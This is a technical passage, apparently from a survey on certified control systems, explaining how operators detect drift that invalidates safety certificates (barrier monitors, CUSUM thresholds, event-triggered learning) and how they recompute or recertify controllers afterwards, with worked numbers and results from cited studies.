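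If the only known limit were that the distance cannot become negative, the monitor would have to divide by the distance itself. At a distance of 5, the divisor would be 250 times larger, and the evidence would accumulate much more slowly. Cao and colleagues' monitor caps the stake at 1/B(x) because it likewise assumes only that B cannot become negative. If B is 0.20 and can fall by at most 0.01 in a step, the stake can safely be as high as 100 instead of 5. But the limit on the fall must also be correct in any changed environment where the certificate is still valid.

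The monitor reserves some of its initial wealth and regularly uses part of that reserve to start new bets. This is the shrinking budget from change detection, and it bounds the probability of ever raising an alarm before the condition first fails.

Giacobbe and colleagues derive a bound on the detection time as well. Suppose the expected score is at least m at every step after the change, no score exceeds 1, and a bet with wealth ρ uses a stake of m/2. The monitor then raises an alarm within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ if

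N ≥ (8/m²) × ln(1/(αργ)).

Halving the size of the failure therefore quadruples the number of steps. The bound applies only if the condition fails at every step, but many failures are local. The robot's certificate fails on the slope and holds elsewhere, so an average over all past steps may show no failure even if the slope is dangerous.

To detect local failures, the monitor predicts the next score from earlier scores at nearby states and bets only if the prediction is positive. The next table compares this method with one that weights all retained scores equally and one that favours recent scores. Each setting had 50 runs with α = 0.05.

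| Change in the system | Steps where the condition fails | Runs detected, equal weights | Runs detected, recent scores | Runs detected, nearby states | Median delay, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3,043 steps |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 732 steps |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | — |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 steps |
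| Linear controller, 5% feedback loss | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 | — |
| Linear controller, 20% feedback loss | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,264 steps |

In the building, the condition held on average along the trajectory, so the first two methods had almost nothing to bet on. Using nearby states raised detections from 0 to 50 out of 50. Recording stormy and calm runs separately has the same advantage.

This method cannot help when the failure is small but present everywhere. With a 5% loss of feedback, the average score was only about 0.0096, and every method detected fewer than half the runs. A 20% loss made the average about four times larger. For these averages, the bound gives delays of about 570,000 and 35,000 steps. The median delay for the larger loss was 1,349 to 2,264 steps, depending on the method. The bound is very conservative, but it correctly reflects how much harder the smaller failure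 is to detect.

Looking only at nearby states can also waste data. In a synthetic test where the condition failed persistently, equal weights gave a median detection delay of 2,126 steps, compared with 3,351 for a mixture of distance scales. When the failure began later, favouring recent scores reduced the median delay from 3,204 steps to 668. Since the operator rarely knows which pattern to expect, dividing the wealth among all three methods is safer than choosing one.

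### Testing the model instead of the certificate

The third monitor from October 2026 tests the model behind a certificate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a robust model, which gives a range for the probability of each next state. The monitor raises an alarm when the observed transitions no longer fit these ranges.

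In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent moves the opposite way. Wind then raises the success probability to 0.95 for moves right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves left. When the agent tries to move right, the monitor can multiply its wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Under the model, the expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is valid. If the agent always tries to move right in the wind, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

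How quickly a monitor learns good bets depends on the information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitors on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tried to move left 90% of the time:

- A monitor that learned each cell and action separately took about 2,100 steps.
- A monitor that used only the probability the model gave to each outcome took about 1,200.
- A monitor that knew the cells' positions took about 350, because it could learn from all cells at once that the wind blew to the right.
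- An ideal monitor that knew the wind in advance took about 130.

The second monitor fails completely if the agent moves left and right equally often. Moves then succeed 75% of the time overall, as the model predicts, even though its probability for each direction is wrong.

Their recommended monitor splits its wealth among 300 randomly chosen betting rules. They tested it in 925 combinations of environment and model error, including 148 in which the model was correct. The false alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5% in all 148. In the other combinations, their monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm, while the two earlier kinds missed 15.8% and 21.5%. However, the method needs a finite set of states, so an engineer would have to divide a continuous state such as speed or position into cells.

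Much like a disturbance alarm, an alarm from this monitor means that the environment no longer fits the certificate's assumptions, but the barrier condition may still hold. For example, wind that pushes the agent away from an unsafe cell would trigger an alarm even though it makes the system safer. The model monitor is most useful when an engineer has verified the barrier for every transition probability in the robust model, because the certificate then remains valid for as long as the environment stays within that model's ranges.

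### What alarms and silence mean

An alarm from a barrier monitor is evidence against the barrier condition only at the states the system visited. The condition can fail while V stays low. In a million runs of the oscillator test with extra noise, about 47% raised an alarm under the patient threshold, but none left the safe set.

The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose drift moves the range of ξ from between −1 and 1 to between −0.7 and 1.3. From x = 0.4, the expected value of B rises from 0.16 to 0.187, so the barrier condition is false. But the factor 0.5 + 1.5ξ is at most 2.45 in size, and x(1 − x²) is at most 0.385. The next state therefore lies between −0.95 and 0.95, and the system can never leave the safe set.

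After an alarm, the operator no longer has a proof that V is at most B(x₀), but still needs the violation record to determine whether V exceeds 0.05. Storms can cause alarms here too, unless the engineer includes the weather in the state and finds a barrier that satisfies the condition in every kind of weather.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the monitor provides no information about states the system has not visited and can miss small failures at states it has visited, as in the tank experiment with the lower burst probability.

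A change in the starting states can make the guarantee worse without breaking the barrier condition. If runs used to start where B is 0.05 and now start where it is 0.10, the monitor correctly raises no alarm, but the barrier guarantees only that V is at most 0.10. The operator should therefore record B(x₀) for every run and check that its average stays below 0.05. The other two barrier conditions need no statistics, because a single unsafe state with B below 1 disproves one and a single state with negative B disproves the other.

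If a system has no randomness, the absence of an alarm can prove that the barrier condition will hold for the near future. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, repeatedly calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach in that period, and check the condition throughout the region. This takes much less computation than checking every possible state. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹² points in six dimensions, while a path through it needs only about 100. But the calculation relies on assumed limits on how the system can move, and if drift breaks those limits, the region may not contain the system's future states and the proof no longer holds.

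## Deciding when an alarm should trigger recomputation

After an alarm, the operator can keep running and monitor more closely, restrict operation to milder conditions, switch to a fallback, recompute the certificate for the same controller, or redesign the controller. The right choice depends on whether the alarm is evidence about V or only about the disturbances or a barrier.

### What justifies each response

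| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer observation | Changed disturbances, a barrier alarm or a mild excess of violations | Any excess violations continue |
| Restricted operation | Violations concentrated in conditions that the operator can predict | Fewer runs, and a biased record |
| Fallback | Strong evidence that V exceeds 0.05 | Lost performance |
| New certificate, same controller | Changed disturbances, but an acceptable violation rate | New data |
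| Redesign | A violation rate that the operator cannot accept | More new data, and a changed system |

Recomputing the certificate does not make the controller safer. If the violation probability V has risen to 0.10, a true certificate for the same controller must have a risk bound ε of at least 0.10, so recomputing helps only if the operator can accept that risk. It makes more sense when the disturbances have changed but violations remain rare, because the new certificate gives a guarantee about the current environment instead of the old one.

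Some changes justify neither. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the harm of keeping an old model by its expected performance on the queries it receives, so a shift in the data that barely affects those queries does not justify retraining. The stronger headwind in the earlier example is such a change.

The fallback also has to work in the changed environment. Returning to an earlier controller helps if a software update caused the violations, but after environmental drift that controller's certificate is as outdated as the current one. A full stop avoids this problem but can be wasteful. In the robot-arm trial, many of the stopped runs would have stayed inside the box.

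### A warning level and a withdrawal level

The operator can use one CUSUM with two thresholds. In the running example, the CUSUM is tuned for a rise from 0.05 to 0.10. It triggers a warning at 16, which five violations within 17 runs are enough to reach, and withdrawal of the certificate at 970, the threshold from the earlier cost calculation.

| Level | Response | False alarms at V = 0.05 | False alarms at V = 0.03 | Average delay at V = 0.10 |
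|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Observe and prepare | Every 10 days | Every 3 to 4 months | 1 day |
| 970 | Withdraw and use the fallback | Every 2 years | Practically never | 3 days |

After a warning, the operator checks the sensors, replays recent runs, increases audits and prepares the fallback. The engineer can also start collecting new scenarios. An alarm from the disturbance detector or a barrier monitor justifies the same steps. The warning ends when the CUSUM falls back to 1, which takes about 60 runs if V is 0.01. If the CUSUM reaches 970, the operator stops relying on the certificate, even if nobody has found a cause.

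Restricting operation after a warning can create a loop. Suppose the operator cancels all runs in strong crosswinds. Violations become rare, the CUSUM falls, the operator lifts the restriction, and the violations return. The certificate covers the full range of winds, so the violation record should too. Replaying the controller against the winds measured during cancelled runs keeps the record complete.

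### Event-triggered learning

Control engineers have studied a similar decision under the name event-triggered learning, in which a statistical test decides when to learn a new model of the system. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control*, introduced the idea for two devices that share a network. Both devices predict the state of a system with the same model, and the first sends a measurement only when the prediction error becomes too large. If the model is accurate, the average time between messages should match the value that the model implies. The trigger starts a learning experiment when the average of the last N times differs from this value by at least

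τ √(ln(2/η) / (2N)),

where τ is the longest time allowed between messages and η is the permitted false alarm probability for one check. This is Hoeffding's inequality again. If the expected time itself comes from simulations, the threshold has to be larger.

Solowjow and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole. They added weights to the pole after 240 seconds, and messages became more frequent. To avoid reacting to short disturbances, they required the deviation to last 120 seconds before learning could begin. With the new model, the observed and expected times between messages matched again.

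*Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) applies the idea to control performance. The controller minimises a quadratic cost, a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. The trigger adds up this cost J over the last 200 time steps and compares the total with the distribution the model predicts.

For a linear system with Gaussian noise, they derived the moment-generating function of J,

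M(ξ) = E[exp(ξJ)] = det(I − 2ξΩΣ)^(−1/2).

Ω contains the cost weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the states in the window. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(ξJ) gives the Chernoff bound

Prob(J ≥ κ) ≤ M(ξ) exp(−ξκ).

Setting the right-hand side to η/2 and solving for κ gives

κ = (ln M(ξ) + ln(2/η)) / ξ.

The upper threshold is the smallest such κ over all positive ξ for which M exists. Negative values of ξ give a lower threshold in the same way, and the trigger fires when J leaves the interval between the two thresholds. Σ includes the correlations between time steps, so the derivation doesn't need independent observations.

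In a simulation with four changes, this trigger detected each one within 50 to 280 steps. A trigger that averaged costs and used Hoeffding's inequality took 435 to 2,480 steps and missed one change, even though its permitted error was 25% instead of 1%.

The hardware test used a rotary pendulum measured 500 times a second. Schlüter and colleagues deliberately started with a slightly wrong model and required the cost to stay outside the interval for ten seconds before the trigger fired. The cost soon exceeded the upper threshold but briefly dropped below it at 7.8 seconds, which restarted the wait, so the trigger fired at 17.8 seconds. The average cost was roughly twice as high before the update as after it. About six minutes into the run, they added a weight to the pendulum, and the trigger detected the change at 374 seconds.

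The ten-second wait accounted for more than half of the first delay, but it was meant to limit false alarms. The permitted error of 1% applies to each check separately. In long simulations, fewer than 0.01% of checks were false alarms, but at 500 checks a second that could still produce up to three a minute. An anytime-valid test or a CUSUM controls false alarms over repeated checks without such a wait.

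A trigger based on cost should lead to a warning, not withdrawal of the certificate, because the cost can double without any violations and the trigger also fires when the cost is unexpectedly low.

### Testing the model's parameters

A trigger can also test the model itself. *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2022) uses a Kalman filter to estimate the entries of the system matrices A and B, updating the estimate and its uncertainty after each measurement. The trigger fires when the squared distance between this estimate and the current model, scaled by the estimate's uncertainty, exceeds a chi-square threshold.

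The filter's estimate is often too imprecise to use as a new model, because a well-controlled system hardly moves and its data are mostly noise. After an alarm, the controller therefore deliberately moves the system for 200 steps, within its limits, before updating the model. Schlor and colleagues simulated a motor whose load changed twice in 3,000 steps, and compared this method with updating at every step and with never updating.

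| Average squared parameter error, × 10⁻³ | Triggered | At every step | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole simulation | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Without the learning experiments | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Triggered updating gave by far the most accurate model between experiments, but during each experiment the controller still used a model known to be wrong, so constant updating had the lower error over the whole simulation. If the errors stayed the same, triggered updating would do better once changes were more than about 2,300 steps apart. Constant updating and never updating both led to slight constraint violations, so a low average error doesn't guarantee safe control.

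*Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control* (Muthirayan, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that constantly adds small random inputs to keep the data informative, so it doesn't need a separate learning experiment. It estimates the system in consecutive windows and declares a change when the latest estimate differs too much from any earlier one since the last detection. It then discards the old data and starts a new baseline.

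Compared with the best controller in a standard class that switches at each change, the total excess cost over T steps with Γ changes provably grows roughly like Γ^(1/5) T^(4/5). The excess cost per step tends to zero as long as Γ grows more slowly than T. But the window length and the size of the random inputs depend on Γ, which an operator rarely knows.

The simulations are less convincing. With one controller setting, the method beat re-estimating the system in every window, but with another it did better in one test and worse in the other. Muthirayan and colleagues also drew new system matrices at every time step, so the simulations don't show how the method performs when changes are rare, the case that matters most for a certificate.

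### Operating only with evidence of safety

The CUSUM rule lets the controller run until there is evidence that it is unsafe. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, March 2026) instead describes Drift2Act, a method that lets a machine-learning model make predictions only while there is evidence that it is safe. Drift2Act audits a random sample of the last 1,024 inputs and calculates an anytime-valid upper bound on the error rate in that window. If the bound is at most 0.20, the model continues, with small corrections where useful. Otherwise, Drift2Act hands decisions to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model.

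An audit costs 0.05 units, a handover 0.3, a return to an earlier model 1.5 and retraining 12. Cooldowns prevent another retraining for 800 steps and another return for 400. The audit size rises from 8 to 32, which works like a warning level, when the bound comes within 0.02 of the limit or a drift signal is strong. It rises to 64 when the bound exceeds the limit.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method on tissue images from several hospitals, with audit results arriving after 50 steps. They counted a violation at each step where the error rate on the model's own predictions exceeded 0.20.

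| Method | Total cost | Violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining every 1,200 steps | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapting at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

On a second set of images, Drift2Act had one violation, compared with 14 for scheduled retraining.

These results are hard to reconcile with the published formulas. The bound is the audited error rate plus an allowance for sampling error, which for 64 audits is about 0.31 at the first step and larger later. Even if all 64 audits found no error, the bound would stay above 0.20, so the model would never be allowed to run. Yet Lamaakal and colleagues report unnecessary interventions in only 10% of steps. The reported costs are also inconsistent. Adapting costs one unit per step, so adapting at every step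 of the 74-step recovery should cost at least 74 units, but the reported total is 58. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

The principle is still useful where using a fallback has little downside and violations are serious, but a certificate needs a tighter bound. Suppose V is 0.01 and 1% of audited runs are violations. With the same kind of allowance, bringing the upper bound below 0.05 would take about 6,600 audited runs, while the binomial confidence sequence used earlier needs about 300 with the same permitted error of 5%.

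The window also delays the response. If V rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the average over 1,024 runs takes about 455 runs to exceed 0.05, whereas the CUSUM reaches its withdrawal level in about 300.

### Triggered or scheduled recomputation

According to *When to Retrain* (2026), production systems commonly retrain at regular intervals, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated policy is better. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) found that, in a synthetic environment, retraining in response to errors gave a significantly better trade-off between error and the number of retrainings than retraining at regular intervals. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proposes judging a policy by its retraining costs and average performance over a chosen period.

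We can make the same comparison for the running example. Suppose a harmful drift occurs once a year at a random time, each recomputation adds the same loss as five violations, and recomputing fully repairs the problem. The next table gives the approximate yearly loss, counting only violations above the certified level.

| Policy | V rises to 0.10 | V rises to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 27 days | 135 | 81 |
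| CUSUM alarm at 970 | 22 | 84 |
| CUSUM alarm, and also every 90 days | 43 | 56 |

For a rise to 0.10, the best fixed schedule recomputes every 27 days, but the alarm's loss is still only about one-sixth as large. For a rise to 0.06, the alarm takes about 77 days on average to go off, and the 27-day schedule has a slightly lower loss. A 60-day schedule would reduce the loss further, to about 60. An operator who doesn't know how large the drift will be should therefore combine an alarm with an infrequent schedule.

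These figures assume immediate recomputation, but *When to Retrain* emphasises that the old model stays in service until its replacement is ready. If the engineer needs another 953 scenarios from the field, collecting them takes nine and a half days. At V = 0.10, the old controller would produce about 48 violations above the certified level in that time, compared with 15 before the alarm. Switching promptly to a fallback can therefore matter more than detecting the drift a day earlier. The operator can keep recording the wind while the fallback is in control.

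### How recomputation can go wrong

Noise can trigger repeated recomputation. *Distributed Edge-to-Cloud Architecture for Continual Harmonic Load Modeling* (2026) describes a trade-off in setting the accuracy threshold for retraining models of electrical loads. A high threshold triggers retraining after minor, temporary changes, while a low one delays the response to real changes. The system releases a retrained model only if it is accurate enough on new data held out from training. A controller redesign needs a similar check because one unnecessary redesign can introduce a new fault.

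A minimum interval between recomputations also helps. *Self-Identifying Internal Model-Based Online Optimization* (2025) uses one, and keeps the previous controller if the new design problem has no solution. If the operator has withdrawn that controller's certificate, it is safer to stay on the fallback, both during the interval and when the new problem has no solution.

Recomputing too early can produce a misleading certificate. Suppose V jumps to 0.10 and the alarm comes 300 runs later. If the engineer immediately uses the last 953 runs as scenarios, only 31% of them come from the new environment. A certificate that bounds V at 0.05 would then apply to the mixture of old and new runs, and V in the new environment could be as high as 0.05/0.31, or about 0.16. The engineer should use only runs recorded after the change and check that the disturbances have stopped drifting. If the unusual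 weather ends before the new certificate is ready, the old controller may again be the better choice.

A new controller can also change the detector's data. The cost, the margin and the states visited all depend on the controller, so their old thresholds no longer apply. Even the operating conditions may change, as they did under the new dispatch rule in the power-network example. The learning experiment also produces misleading data because it deliberately moves the system. Schlüter and colleagues therefore switch their trigger off during learning and wait for the system to settle, but a second change during that time can go unnoticed.

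### Resetting the detector

After a redesign, the operator should start a new violation record and reset the CUSUM to zero. The record should contain only runs or replays of the new controller that the engineer did not use to design or certify it. The baseline is the new certificate's certified level, so this detector needs no calibration period.

After a recomputation, detectors that compare the system with its normal behaviour need a waiting period before they resume testing. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025), which adapts models of industrial processes, determines the statistical properties of each new model before its monitoring tests begin. Solowjow and colleagues clear their moving average after each learning experiment, and in their simulation they waited for 2,000 new message times before testing again. For a certificate, the disturbance detector needs a reference sample from the new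 environment, and any threshold on the margin or cost must be set from runs with the new controller. The violation detector can operate during the wait.

The reset also restarts any guarantee on the average time between false alarms. If the operator instead wants to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, that α has to be divided among successive certificates, just as it is among a detector's restarts.

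If an investigation finds nothing wrong and the operator keeps the same controller, the CUSUM can restart, but the operator should keep a record of the alarm. The probability of a second withdrawal alarm within 77 days is about 10% at V = 0.05 and about 63% at V = 0.06. An operator who treats each alarm as an isolated accident could therefore keep restarting the CUSUM while the certificate remains false. A second alarm soon after the first justifies a new certificate or a redesign, even if the second investigation also finds no cause.

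## Issuing a new certificate after the change

The 953 scenarios behind the old certificate describe an environment that no longer exists, so a new certificate needs new data. Runs collected before the alarm are a poor starting point, even though some come from the changed environment. The operator doesn't know exactly when the drift began, and the runs that led to the alarm are not a fair sample of the new conditions.

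### Estimating when the drift began

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, test every run up to the alarm as a possible start of the drift. If the drift began at run t, the runs from t onwards should fit the new distribution and the earlier runs should fit the old one. One betting test works forwards from t and another works backwards from t − 1. The method discards t if either test gives strong evidence against it, and the remaining runs form a confidence set for when the drift began. The method works with any detector, provided the operator can simulate how it behaves when there is no change.

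In one of their simulations, the mean of normally distributed data rose by one standard deviation, almost the same as the crosswind drift in the running example. The alarm came about 13 observations after the change, and the confidence set contained about 12 candidate onsets. Violations locate the onset much less precisely because they provide about one twenty-fourth as much evidence per run. By proportion, their confidence set would contain around 300 runs, as many as in the whole delay before the certificate's withdrawal. The operator should therefore use the wind record to date the drift.

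The guarantee applies only if the alarm follows a real change. After a false alarm, no set of past runs can contain the onset, because the change has not happened yet and may never happen. No method can remove this condition for a detector with a finite ARL.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, replace the known distributions with ranks. Their method assumes only that the data before the change are exchangeable and that the data after it are exchangeable. With high confidence, runs after the last candidate changepoint come from the new environment, and Saha and Ramdas suggest using them to retrain or recalibrate a system. Older methods for locating a change in a fixed data set are not valid here because the alarm determines where the data end.

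### Why the runs behind the alarm mislead

A run known to come from the new environment may still be unsuitable for a certificate. Suppose the CUSUM with a withdrawal level of 970 raises an alarm n runs after its last restart. For that to happen, these runs must contain at least 9.2 + 0.072n violations, whatever the true value of V. If n is 200, there are at least 24 violations, a rate of at least 12%.

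Suppose the alarm is false and V is exactly 0.05. An engineer who treats the 200 runs as an ordinary sample gets a 99% upper bound on V of about 0.18. A standard test on the same runs also rejects V ≤ 0.05 with a p-value below 0.001, but this doesn't independently confirm the alarm because the test counts the same violations again. A redesign based on these runs would be too cautious, because they contain too many of the disturbances that caused violations under the old controller.

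Saha and Ramdas make the general point that standard intervals calculated from the data between the estimated onset and the alarm do not have valid coverage, because both endpoints are random. They calculate a confidence sequence from every candidate onset up to the alarm and take the union of the intervals. The error probabilities of the set of candidate onsets and of the confidence sequences add up. The resulting interval is valid, but it is wide when the detector is fast, because few runs then fall between the onset and the alarm.

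### Sampling afresh, and when old scenarios still help

The clean remedy is to use only runs that begin after the alarm. If runs are independent, the alarm cannot have influenced them, and the original scenario theorem applies again. A full redesign at the original settings needs 953 new runs, which take about 9.5 days on the fallback.

Reweighting the old scenarios can shorten this if the engineer knows exactly what changed. In the storm example, suppose the share of stormy days rises from 10% to 20%, but stormy and calm days are otherwise unchanged. Keeping every stormy scenario and a random four-ninths of the calm ones leaves about 476 scenarios with the new mix. But learning the new share of storms takes many days of weather.

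Priye and colleagues found the same limit with their selective classifiers. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers changed the correct outcomes but not the requests, there was no shift in the requests for reweighting to correct. Recalibrating with fresh labels corrected for a 5% change of this kind by roughly halving the share of requests answered, but after a 10% change the recalibrated classifier answered none. Ice on the wings would be such a change for a controller, because the same wind would then have a different effect.

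A new controller can also shift the distribution. Manoharan notes that reweighting would then require the ratio between the new and old distributions, which the engineer doesn't know.

### Testing a fixed controller

For a fixed controller, about 90 consecutive clean runs establish V ≤ 0.05 with 99% confidence, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. These runs take less than a day. Part of the reduction comes from the lower confidence. A redesign at 99% needs only 371 scenarios under the exact tail, while a fixed controller at the original confidence needs the 270 clean runs calculated earlier.

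The old controller will almost certainly fail this test if V has risen to 0.10. The test is useful when only the disturbance detector raised an alarm, when the unusual weather has passed, or when the engineer has a more cautious controller ready. But even a good controller often fails, because a single violation is enough to fail the test. Allowing a few violations helps, provided the operator sets the number in advance.

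| Violations allowed | Runs needed for 99% confidence | Chance of passing at V = 0.01 | Chance of passing at V = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 40% | 16% |
| 1 | 130 | 63% | 26% |
| 2 | 165 | 77% | 36% |
| 3 | 198 | 86% | 44% |

The operator also has to fix the starting point in advance. Waiting for 90 clean runs in a row is not a valid test, because even an unsafe controller will eventually produce such a streak by chance. At V = 0.06, this takes about 4,350 runs on average, or about six weeks.

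Testing a fixed controller also lets the engineer use imperfect data for the design. The test is valid however the engineer chose the controller, so the engineer can use the runs that triggered the alarm in the redesign, as long as the test uses fresh runs. Calafiore's method also separates design from testing. The engineer solves a scenario program with fewer scenarios than the theorem requires, tests the result on new samples, and starts again if it fails. If each attempt has a 60% chance of producing an acceptable design and the test is perfect, the method needs 1.67 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion.

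His aim is to make the optimisation smaller, and the method saves less when test data are scarce. In the running example, a 60% chance corresponds to about 210 scenarios, but a fully supported design based on so few has an average V of 0.047. Distinguishing this from 0.05 would take far longer than the original redesign. Even with 300 scenarios the average is 0.033, and proving that such a design has a V below 0.05 takes more than 1,300 runs. A quick redesign therefore has to be more conservative to pass a short test, which reduces its performance somewhat.

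### Presuming that the controller is unsafe

A betting test can replace the fixed sample size if we reverse its null hypothesis. The null is now that every run has a violation probability of at least 0.05, given what happened before. The gambler bets on clean runs, and the wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ(0.05 − X),

where X is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ is between 0 and 1/0.95. The operator issues the certificate when the wealth reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever doing so while the null is true is at most 1%, however often the operator looks.

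With the stake chosen for V = 0.01, a clean run multiplies the wealth by 1.042 and a violation multiplies it by 0.2. The wealth reaches 100 after 112 clean runs, and each violation adds about 39 more. At V = 0.01, the test takes about 187 runs on average, or just under two days. With the largest possible stake, the first violation reduces the wealth to zero, so the test is the same as the 90-run test.

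The test takes much longer for a controller whose risk V is close to the limit. With the ideal stake for each risk, it takes about 380 runs at V = 0.02, 940 at 0.03 and 4,100 at 0.04. At 0.03 the test is therefore no quicker than collecting scenarios for a full redesign.

Rejecting the null shows only that the risk was below 0.05 at some point during the test. If storms now occur on 20% of days, V is 0.064, which is above the 0.05 limit, but a day and a half of calm weather is enough to issue a certificate because the risk is much lower in calm weather. Betting once a day avoids this error if the weather is independent from day to day, but each clean day multiplies the wealth by at most 1.053, so the certificate takes at least 90 days.

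A confidence sequence has a similar limitation. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which tests whether an updated model is worse than its predecessor, explains that under drift its confidence sequence describes a weighted average over the whole audit. The sequence missed even a moving average in 6.3% of simulated streams with gradual drift and 15.6% of those with sudden bursts. Restarting it on a sliding window reduced these rates to 0.01% and 6.5%.

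### Certifying safety margins during operation

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies the reversed null to a robot whose model is inaccurate. Its barrier function h is positive in the safe region, so high values are good, unlike with the barrier B used earlier. At each step, the controller predicts h after the next move and allows the move only if the prediction, minus a safety margin c, is at least a fixed fraction of the current h. If the actual h is at most c below the prediction, the true barrier condition holds.

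A larger margin is safer but restricts the robot more. The robot starts with a conservative fallback margin. The method assumes that this margin is always large enough and always leaves a permissible move. Meanwhile, the robot tests a list of smaller candidate margins. The null hypothesis for each candidate is that, at every step, the shortfall exceeds that margin with probability at least α.

The paper's worked example sets α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. The wealth must reach 20 to keep the probability of false certification at or below 5%. It can do so in 62 consecutive steps without an exceedance, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6.

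All candidates can use this threshold without dividing the permitted error among them. A shortfall that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so larger margins always have at least as much wealth. The proof tracks the wealth of the largest candidate that has been insufficient so far. If that candidate's risk falls below α, the proof switches to a smaller one, whose wealth is no higher. The tracked wealth therefore cannot grow on average, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of any false certification. An engineer could test a series of increasingly cautious controllers in the same way, by replaying all of them against the same fresh disturbances. This requires that whenever one controller fails on a run, all the less cautious ones fail on it too.

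A certified candidate may have become insufficient since its test. In a simulation with stock prices, a margin of 0.023 passed on day 725, but its risk later rose above the limit again. Trakas and colleagues therefore test against a limit α that is stricter than the required limit α₀. They calculate how much the risk could have risen since the test from the change in the robot's state and input and a bound on the change in the disturbance distribution. The robot uses a candidate only if this possible increase is at most α₀ − α, and otherwise returns to the fallback. New tests start at regular intervals, each with a smaller share of the error budget, so that certificates based on recent evidence can replace old ones.

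The same idea works for a scenario certificate. If the total variation distance between the test conditions and later operation is at most 0.01, a test against 0.04 supports a certificate for 0.05. At V = 0.01, this test takes about 277 runs instead of 187.

### The navigation experiments

In the main experiment, a simulated robot drove through a maze with walls and cones while random displacements pushed it off course. The size distribution of these displacements varied over time. The risk limit α₀ was 0.30 per step. The next table gives averages over 200 runs per method, with α = 0.25 and a permitted error of 20%. Quantile tracking, an existing method, controls only the long-run average rate of exceedances.

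| Method | Average margin, share of fallback | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs that exceeded the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin only | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Certified, crude allowance | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, refined allowance | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |

The certified method with the refined allowance was almost as fast as quantile tracking and never exceeded the risk limit. Across all settings, at most 2.5% of runs contained a false certification, well below the permitted error. But the benefit depended almost entirely on how tightly Trakas and colleagues could bound later increases in risk. With the crude allowance, the robot kept close to the fallback margin and saved no time. Lowering α to 0.20 left more room for such increases and reduced the average margin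 under the crude allowance from 0.97 to 0.82 of the fallback. Under the refined allowance, the same change raised the average from 0.52 to 0.61 because the stricter test took longer to pass.

In the experiments, the controller had a correct bound on how much the disturbance distribution could change. An operator rarely has such a bound after an unexpected drift, and without it the guarantee does not extend beyond the test. The guarantee also applies to each step separately. With these settings, the paper's bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region reaches 1 within five steps after the first possible certificate. An operator who needs a guarantee for a whole run should test whole runs.

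### What each null hypothesis controls

The null hypothesis of the monitoring test is that the certificate is valid. The test limits false alarms, but V can still be high when there is no alarm. Reversing the test makes the null hypothesis that the controller is unsafe, which limits false certification instead. V may be low even if the reversed test does not support a certificate.

The original scenarios supported the certificate with confidence 1 − β, so it is reasonable to presume validity before the alarm. After a withdrawal alarm, the operator can no longer rely on that support. With the reversed test, the operator keeps the fallback in control until fresh evidence supports the controller.

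### Updating without waiting for an alarm

Berger and Jungers update the design at every step by solving a scenario program, and they learn how many scenarios N it needs. After each solution, they record N and the design's risk. They estimate θ from these records, using the Beta distribution described earlier with θ in place of d. They then choose the smallest N that should keep the risk below its limit with the required confidence. If the scenario distribution stays fixed and the same number of scenarios always determines the solution, the method provably converges to within one scenario of the optimal N.

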